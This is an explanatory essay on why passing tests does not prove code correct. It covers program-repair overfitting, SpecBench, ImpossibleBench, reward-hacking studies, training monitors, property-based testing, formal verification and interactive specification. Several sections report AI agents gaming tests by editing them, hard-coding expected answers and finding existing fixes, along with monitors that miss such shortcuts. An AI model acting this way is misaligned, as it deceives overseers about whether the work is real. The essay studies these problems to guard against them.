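An automatic repair tool starts with a faulty program and a test suite in which at least one test fails. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, makes random changes, such as deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the program, and runs the tests on each version. It stops when a version passes them all or time runs out. Its developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 defects in C programs.

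Qi, Long and colleagues checked those fixes in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015) and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output even on the tests' own inputs, because some of the test scripts didn't check the output. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 amounted to a single deletion. In the library example, if `send_fine` crashed whenever it emailed a member, deleting the line that sends the email would stop the crash, and the function would pass any test suite that doesn't check for the email.

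Qi and colleagues then built a tool that can only delete code. It found correct patches for three defects, one more than GenProg. They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its wrong patches, and it produced no patches. The better tests removed the false passes, but GenProg's random changes rarely included a correct fix. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports a similar result for 224 bugs. Automatically generated tests changed the patches but didn't turn wrong ones into right ones. Le, Thung and colleagues found that tools that work out a patch by analysing the program's logic can also produce wrong patches that pass their tests.

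In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured this fitting to tests by running program-repair tools on faulty versions of six short student programs. Each exercise had two test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the description and one that a tool mostly generated from a correct solution. The repair tools used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers tested those patches on the other. The median patch passed every test the tools had used but only 75% of the tests in the other suite. Patches were worse when the tools had fewer tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break something than to fix it.

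The students' final versions also failed some of the other tests and did not differ significantly from the tools' patches. But the students saw only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, not the tests themselves. So a program can do badly on unseen tests because of ordinary mistakes, even if nobody fitted it to the visible ones.

### Why the share of false passes rises

Suppose a test suite rejects 94% of wrong programs. If a programmer gets nine programs in ten right, fewer than 1% of the programs that pass will be wrong. If a random search tries 99 wrong changes for every right one, about 86% of those that pass will be wrong. The tests are equally good in both cases, but a far larger share of what the search produces is wrong.

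Reinforcement learning on test results repeats this selection many times. In a common method, the model attempts a task several times, say eight, and each attempt gets 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training software then subtracts the group's average from each result. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass scores +0.75 and each fail scores −0.25. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

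This method's scores don't depend on why an attempt passed. If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If seven genuine attempts fail and the eighth passes by cheating, the cheating attempt scores +0.875 and is the only one that training reinforces.

A shortcut that is rare at first can take over if it passes more often than genuine work. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts. The shortcut passes 90% of the time but never solves the task, while genuine attempts pass 40% of the time and are correct whenever they pass. If each round of training changes the share of each approach in proportion to its pass rate, the result is:

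| Rounds of training | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts that pass | Attempts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 41% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 42% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 50% | 32% |
| 6 | 57% | 68% | 17% |
| 8 | 87% | 83% | 5% |

Anyone who saw only the pass rate would think the model had become twice as good. Real training also improves the genuine attempts, and if those also passed 90% of the time, the shortcut would have no advantage. The shortcut's advantage is greatest on tasks the model can't yet do and on tasks whose tests reject correct code.

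### SpecBench: visible features, hidden combinations

An agent can also fit a program to its tests without any training, by revising the program until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, whose reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser of the JSON data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as its budget allows. The researchers then run hidden tests on the result.

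The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, and a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that fully follows it should pass both suites. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. One database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

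In about 2,000 runs, with agents that included Codex and Claude Code, the programs usually came close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied much more. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. However, size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

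Models that did better on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, although their visible scores barely differed from those of weaker models. Even so, Claude Code averaged gaps of 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its search for a solution.

Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. In one run on the C compiler task, for example, an early candidate was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Because the search ranked candidates by their visible score, it later replaced this compiler with a program that had memorised the answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones.

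Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar trend in earlier experiments on making code faster. Agents often improved the speed measure they could see without improving performance in realistic use. The gap between their success rates on the visible measure and in realistic use grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100.

### Gaming or ordinary failure?

When the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare, although the name "reward hacking gap" suggests that agents cheated. Much more often, the features worked separately but failed together, or the program mishandled unusual cases. Zhao and colleagues say that the database with the 65-point gap was not a deliberate hack.

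Tests that combine features are also harder to pass. If each feature works 95% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs four of them will pass only about 81% of the time, a 14-point gap without any gaming. Larger programs have more features that can interfere with one another, which could explain why the gap grows with size. The smaller gaps of stronger models also fit this explanation, since those models should handle combinations better.

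Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents had neglected combinations because no visible test rewarded them. When they added combined tests to the visible suite, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Apparently the agents couldn't build some of the combinations even when visible tests rewarded them.

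A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, without using SpecBench, also passed more of the visible tests (97.8%) than the hidden ones (83.3%). It handled nearly all valid programs but accepted many invalid ones, because the suite of more than 900 programs used in its development contained only valid code. This is an ordinary blind spot, much like that of the bowling programs that accepted throws of 11 pins. The hidden tests for this task also do more than combine features, since 61 of the 299 check that the compiler rejects invalid programs.

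The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but it doesn't reliably measure cheating. Researchers could separate cheating from differences in test difficulty by giving the same tasks to agents that never see the visible tests. Any gap that remained would come from the hidden tests being harder.

### Tests that contradict the request

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They altered the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written task descriptions. In the leap-year example, a test might pass only if the code treats 2023 as a leap year. In some tasks they changed one expected result like this, and in others they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the tests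 were wrong, so an agent that passed had ignored its instructions.

GPT-5 passed 76% of SWE-bench tasks in which one test's expected result had been changed. When the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote special handling for the tested cases. Cheating was much rarer on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with one changed result.

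The wording of the instructions could greatly change how often models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest instructions. Some of the higher rates are hard to interpret, because the loosest prompt required agents both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was impossible. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

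Giving agents a way to stop and ask for human help lowered the cheating rate further, to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. That model cheated mainly by editing tests, so preventing edits worked better. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, averaged over the models, but also raised the cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

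Models released in 2026 still cheat on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for impossible coding problems:

| Model | No special instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

The newer model did better, especially when told not to cheat. All four rates are multiples of 2.5%, so each could come from as few as 40 attempts. If so, the two models differ by only three attempts in the first column. The rates also aren't directly comparable with ImpossibleBench's, because the problems and prompts may differ. Anthropic wrote later in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

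### Training on a flawed reward

ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so it can't show whether training on test results made them cheat. For *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on hard programming-contest problems, using a grader with known weaknesses to supply the reward. A stricter grader also checked the models' programs, but its results didn't affect training.

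When the prompt described the weaknesses, the models' pass rate rose during training while their strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. When the models had first been trained on documents about the testing system, all four also learned to cheat with a prompt that didn't mention the weaknesses. In that version, the two Qwen models sometimes passed the strict grader, but mainly by writing the tests' answers into their programs, so the strict grader gave false passes too.

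This setup especially favored cheating, because the problems were hard and the models had information about the weaknesses. The results show that models can learn to cheat when the reward is flawed, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides evidence from a company that trains general-purpose models. The team builds its training tasks from real changes to software projects and rewards the model when its patch passes the tests. It treats both kinds of test error as errors in training, because a false pass rewards wrong behaviour and a false fail penalises correct behaviour.

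To remove faulty tasks, the team built an AI judge that explores each project and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The judge agreed with human labels more closely on whether the instructions were clear (91 to 95 out of 100) than on whether the tests matched them (75 to 81), on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty. Training on the filtered tasks gave better results on two SWE-bench variants and about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

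Filtering can't stop a model from finding the answer elsewhere. In one set of training attempts, the model looked for the existing solution 4.3% of the time, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that interfered with the tests or the grading passed less often than average, so the test-based reward favoured searching for the answer over tampering. Tampering may have passed less often because the team had already protected against some of these methods, or because the model tried them when it was stuck.

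The team then added a monitor that reviews everything the model does during an attempt, including its commands, web access and edits. If the monitor finds a known kind of shortcut, the model receives a penalty. The team updates the list of shortcuts as the model finds new ones. The table gives the average results on three SWE-bench variants for models trained with and without the monitor:

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
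|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged ("hacked") | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored model had about 50% more clean passes than the unmonitored one, but its total pass rate was almost 8 points lower. A company that compared the two models by tests alone would have chosen the one that cheated more. During the unmonitored training, the total pass rate could stay high even while the clean rate fell sharply, much as in the simple example with two approaches.

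The comparison measures the monitor's effect, since the filter for faulty tasks stays the same. It probably also overstates the improvement, because the same kind of monitor was used both to train the model and to count the cheating. A model that learned shortcuts the monitor didn't detect would appear to have stopped cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The Qwen monitor may catch more, because it has access to more than the final code and changes over time, but a separate check would give a more reliable count.

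The code behind a "hacked" pass can also be correct. If a model copies the human developers' fix, for example, the code may pass even a perfect test suite. But rewarding that pass trains the model to look for an existing answer, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

### Effects outside the coding task

Training on tests might also change how a model behaves when there are no tests. Researchers at Anthropic, led by MacDiarmid, reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in the company's coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

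Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models. Most of their models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. Olmo 7B, a small model that was one of the worst, misbehaved in 65% of cases on an evaluation called Frame Colleague, but in no more than 5.5% on the other three listed and 12.8% overall. A version trained in the same way but with no chance to cheat also came to misbehave slightly more, so cheating may not explain the whole change.

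In some runs, Golechha and colleagues first trained the models on invented documents about ways to cheat. For two of the four models, this raised the rate of misbehaviour even before any training on coding tasks, an effect MacDiarmid's team hadn't seen. In another setting, a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, learned to cheat and then misbehaved less than before. So the link Anthropic found between learning to cheat on tests and misbehaviour can occur in other models, but it doesn't always.

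In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training makes a model give more weight to the grader's preferences than to those of the people it works for. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's claimed the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

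| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version responded much more to what it had learned about the grader. In a separate set of coding evaluations, the influence of documents that set users against developers, without mentioning a grader, changed comparatively little during training. That makes it less likely that the later version responded more simply because it absorbed documents better in general.

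These results come from one training run that used many kinds of reward, and the versions tested were not the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues provide more specific evidence about cheating on tests. They found that the standard GPT-OSS-120B shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points.

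Models can also pick up cheating from one another's code, without further training. Hu and colleagues took ten passing programs by a model that had learned to cheat and gave them to various models as examples for solving other tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. When an agent reviewed the code, fewer cheating programs got through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

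## What can make up for what tests leave out?

Stronger tests, general rules and machine-checked proofs can reject wrong programs that an ordinary test suite accepts. But they all depend on a correct statement of what the program should do, and AI models often get that statement wrong.

### Writing tests against wrong programs

The most direct remedy is to find wrong programs that pass the existing tests and add tests that reject them. Yu and colleagues built SWE-ABS to do this automatically for SWE-bench, using the human developers' fix for each task as the guide to correct behaviour.

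First, a language model reads the issue, the human fix and the existing tests, and writes more tests. The tool then finds the lines of code that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and requests tests for any that the suite doesn't run. Next, the model writes patches that pass the original tests but contain a subtle mistake. If one of these also passes the enlarged suite, the model writes a test to reject it. If a patch fails even though it behaves just like the human fix, the model loosens the test that rejected it.

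One task in the web framework Django involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number. Those patches failed a new test.

SWE-ABS rejected at least one previously passing patch in 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the top 30 systems lost an average of 14.6 points. On 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the average loss was 16.5 points, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

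Most of the drop in scores came from the simplest step, the first batch of extra tests, which lowered them by 10.3 points. Covering the missed lines lowered scores by another point, and the deliberately wrong patches lowered them by about three more.

The whole process cost about $5 per strengthened task, not counting human work. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required some detail of the human fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the final scores. Without that inspection, the new tests would reject some correct patches. Even the Django test is debatable, since Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

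SWE-ABS also needs a correct solution to start from, which a benchmark provides but a developer asking an agent for a new feature doesn't have. If the human fix is wrong, as in the flipt task, the extra tests may enforce the mistake more thoroughly.

### Keeping some tests hidden

An agent can't tailor a program to tests it has no information about, which is how SpecBench's hidden tests exposed the "compiler" that had memorised its answers. Hiding tests takes little effort, but the written description then has to cover everything they check, or correct programs will fail.

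Hidden tests lose their value as people and agents act on the results. Suppose an agent can't see a suite of leap-year tests but is told how many each submission passes. It can change its answer for one year and submit again. If the score changes, that year is in the suite, and whether the score rose or fell shows the expected answer. After about 400 submissions, the agent could pass every test without working out the leap-year rule.

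Choosing between agents has a milder version of the same effect. If 20 equally good agents each have an even chance of passing each of 100 hidden tests, the best score will be about 59. A company that picks the winner and quotes that score will overstate the agent's ability by about 9 points, because the agent would score around 50 on a fresh set of tests.

Tests also become less reliable once they are published. Yu and colleagues released their strengthened suites, so future models may train on them. The researchers propose strengthening benchmarks again periodically, which would help. They also suggest using the stronger suites as a training signal, but a suite used for training can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

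### Stating a rule for every input

A property-based test checks a rule that should hold for every valid input by running the code on many automatically generated inputs. For example, two years that are 400 years apart are either both leap years or both not, because the calendar repeats every 400 years. The tester can check that `is_leap(1900)` and `is_leap(2300)` match without knowing what either should return.

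This rule catches the 1900 shortcut, `year % 4 == 0 and year != 1900`, which passed all four example tests but returns false for 1900 and true for 2300. Only 1900 exposes the fault among the years 1801 to 2200. A test that draws 200 of these years at random, allowing repeats, therefore has a 1 − (399/400)^200, or about 39%, chance of finding it. Checking all 400 years is certain to find it.

Even then, the rule and the four examples together don't specify the calendar. Consider this function:

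```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and year % 400 != 300
```

A leap-year function can give the right answers for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and repeat its answers every 400 years, but still wrongly treat 2100 and 2200 as leap years. To reject that function, the tester needs another rule about century years.

Incomplete rules are easy to write by accident. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that loses items can still pass, so the tester also has to check that the output contains the same items as the input.

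AI models can now write useful rules for real software. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced Agentic-PBT, instructions for a coding agent to read a program, propose rules it should follow, test them and investigate the failures. It reported 984 likely bugs across 100 Python packages. Its developers reviewed 50 of the more promising reports and judged 28 to be real bugs.

Naziri and colleagues tried Agentic-PBT with Claude Opus 5 on ten widely used programs, including the PostgreSQL database and the GCC compiler. They sent 180 bug reports to the maintainers, who confirmed 109, rejected three and hadn't yet decided on the rest. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new and other people had independently reported the remaining 44.

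Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes, hangs or similar errors. The others concerned wrong results, which a tool that only looks for crashes would miss. For example, a function in the ArangoDB database that replaces one piece of text with another returned nothing when the original text was empty. The agent's test found this by comparing the function's output with that of Python's own version on generated text, and the developers merged a fix the day after confirming the bug.

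The model fees came to about $2.20 per feature tested, but someone also has to sort through the failures. In a random sample of 30 distinct failures, only 9 were real faults, so there were more than two false alarms for each one. (With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 48%.)

These were established programs with manuals, and 78% of the properties came from documentation. An agent's new code may have no documentation except what the agent wrote. If a model takes a property from the code, the property may repeat the code's mistake, much as tests did when models wrote them after seeing a faulty program.

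### Proving that a program never crashes

Formal verification removes the need to sample inputs. Someone writes the requirement as a precise logical statement, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every input the statement covers. For `is_leap`, the statement could be the calendar rule, and a proof that the function follows it would rule out every wrong version described so far.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. The best-known example is the proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), that proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code.

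AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker, a small and trusted program, verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, since the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of OSS-Fuzz's test entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the test program won't crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion on any input under 64 MB,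 which is more inputs than testing could ever try.

OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

This is a much larger scale than seL4's, but the two projects proved different things. A leap-year function that always returns false is wrong but never crashes, so it could still be proved crash-free. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, where a program breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Most of the 123 libraries could therefore give wrong answers, even at the entry points the proofs cover.

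One part of the project came closer to seL4. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. The standard is a precise description of correct behaviour that exists independently of the code, and most business software has no such description.

The 123 no-crash results also assume a simplified model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers. Proofs for x86 are starting to appear. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), Leip presents a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which the security company Zellic believes is the first of its kind to be published. Proofs about compiled code, like this one and Claude's, remove the need to trust the compiler.

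### Does the formal statement mean the right thing?

A proof checker doesn't check whether a property is the one people wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example. If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. Researchers gave an AI model the false claim that it is 51 and asked for a formal version. The model's version required x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

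Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, distinguish a wrong requirement from a wrong model of the program. An AI translating code into a mathematical language can omit something, such as an error the real program has to handle. In one benchmark they cite, AI-written models of real systems scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for matching the actual code. Verifying the compiled code directly avoids most of the risk of a wrong model, but the requirement can still be wrong.

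The danger is greatest when the program is wrong too. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the written requirements for programming-contest problems and programs that people had written to solve them, without saying whether each program was correct. The models had to write a formal specification, and a verifier then tried to prove that the program met it.

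Only about a quarter of the 903 wrong programs got a specification that matched the requirement and exposed the fault. Some wrong programs passed verification, either because the specification was too weak or because the model had copied the program's mistake into it. Copying was the more common cause for all three models. In the leap-year example, a model might read the 1900 shortcut and specify that 1900 is the only exception to the divide-by-4 rule, and the faulty program would then pass verification.

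A successful proof was still informative, depending on the model. The first two columns of figures come from the study's counts. The last column shows how many verified programs would be wrong if half of the submitted programs were wrong.

| Model | Correct programs verified | Wrong programs verified | Share of verified programs that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |
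| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |

A failed proof is weak evidence that a program is wrong, because 75% to 85% of the correct programs also failed, depending on the model. Often the model's specification contained syntax errors, or the verifier couldn't complete the proof.

Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, and agents that can revise their work may do much better. According to ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark called CLEVER. The benchmark's stricter scoring accepted 81.3%, still far more than the quarter in Wang's study. But Wang's task was harder in one important way, because the models had a faulty program in front of them.

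Specifications can also be correct but too weak to catch many bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that AI-written conditions on what a function should return caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. Older models such as GPT-4 wrote those conditions.

Ordinary tests can help check a specification. For example, a leap-year specification should accept "false" for 2100 and reject "true". A computer can often check this directly, but someone still has to think of testing 2100. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark in which running specifications on test cases caught errors that AI judges missed. Tolmach and Klaus report that AI judges overlooked about a quarter of the faulty specifications in one study.

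### Asking the person who knows

Someone usually knows what the tests leave out, so the last remedy is to get that information from them. The easiest way is to keep a written description alongside the tests. The description gives general rules, such as the $10 limit, and the tests settle details it leaves vague. When the two conflict, someone can find out which is wrong before the agent builds the wrong thing.

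A person can also review the tests an AI writes. A librarian who sees a test expecting a $12 fine for a book 60 days late will spot the missing limit at once, without reading the program. Reviewers catch wrong expectations much more easily than missing cases, because they have to notice a missing case without seeing anything that points to it.

TiCoder turns this review into a short series of questions. The tool's first version appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). As *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes, a model generates several candidate programs and a set of tests from the user's description. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, ranks the tests, and shows the user the top one. The user answers that the program should pass the test, that it should fail the test, or that the input isn't valid. TiCoder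 uses the answer to discard or demote candidates, then asks about another test.

Suppose half the candidates for the library program include the $10 limit and half don't. The user is asked whether the fine for a book 60 days late should be $10, and the answer eliminates one half. If every question split the remaining candidates evenly, three answers would reduce eight programs to one. At the end, the user has a ranked list of programs and a set of approved tests to keep.

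*Intent Formalization* reports a study of 15 developers in which those using TiCoder were about twice as likely to judge correctly whether AI-written code was right. That is a large benefit, but the study was small. TiCoder also can't ask about a requirement that the model's code and tests both miss. If every candidate lacks the limit and no generated test goes beyond 50 days, TiCoder won't ask about the limit. The user also has to know the answer, and people still working out what they want may not.

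*AfterVibe* describes a different approach, recovering a written specification after a coding conversation ends. The specification passes if a model can use it to write a program that behaves like the original. This shows that the specification describes the program well, but not that the program is correct. If the original lacks the $10 limit, the specification and the new program can lack it too, and the specification can still pass.

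The main drawback of all these checks is the human attention they require. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, recommends asking people only where the expected behaviour is unclear, and storing their answers with the tests. It also calls for comparing this approach with having a developer approve every test. Targeted questions would save time, but only if the model can detect when the user's intent is unclear, which it would fail to do if it had confidently overlooked the $10 limit.
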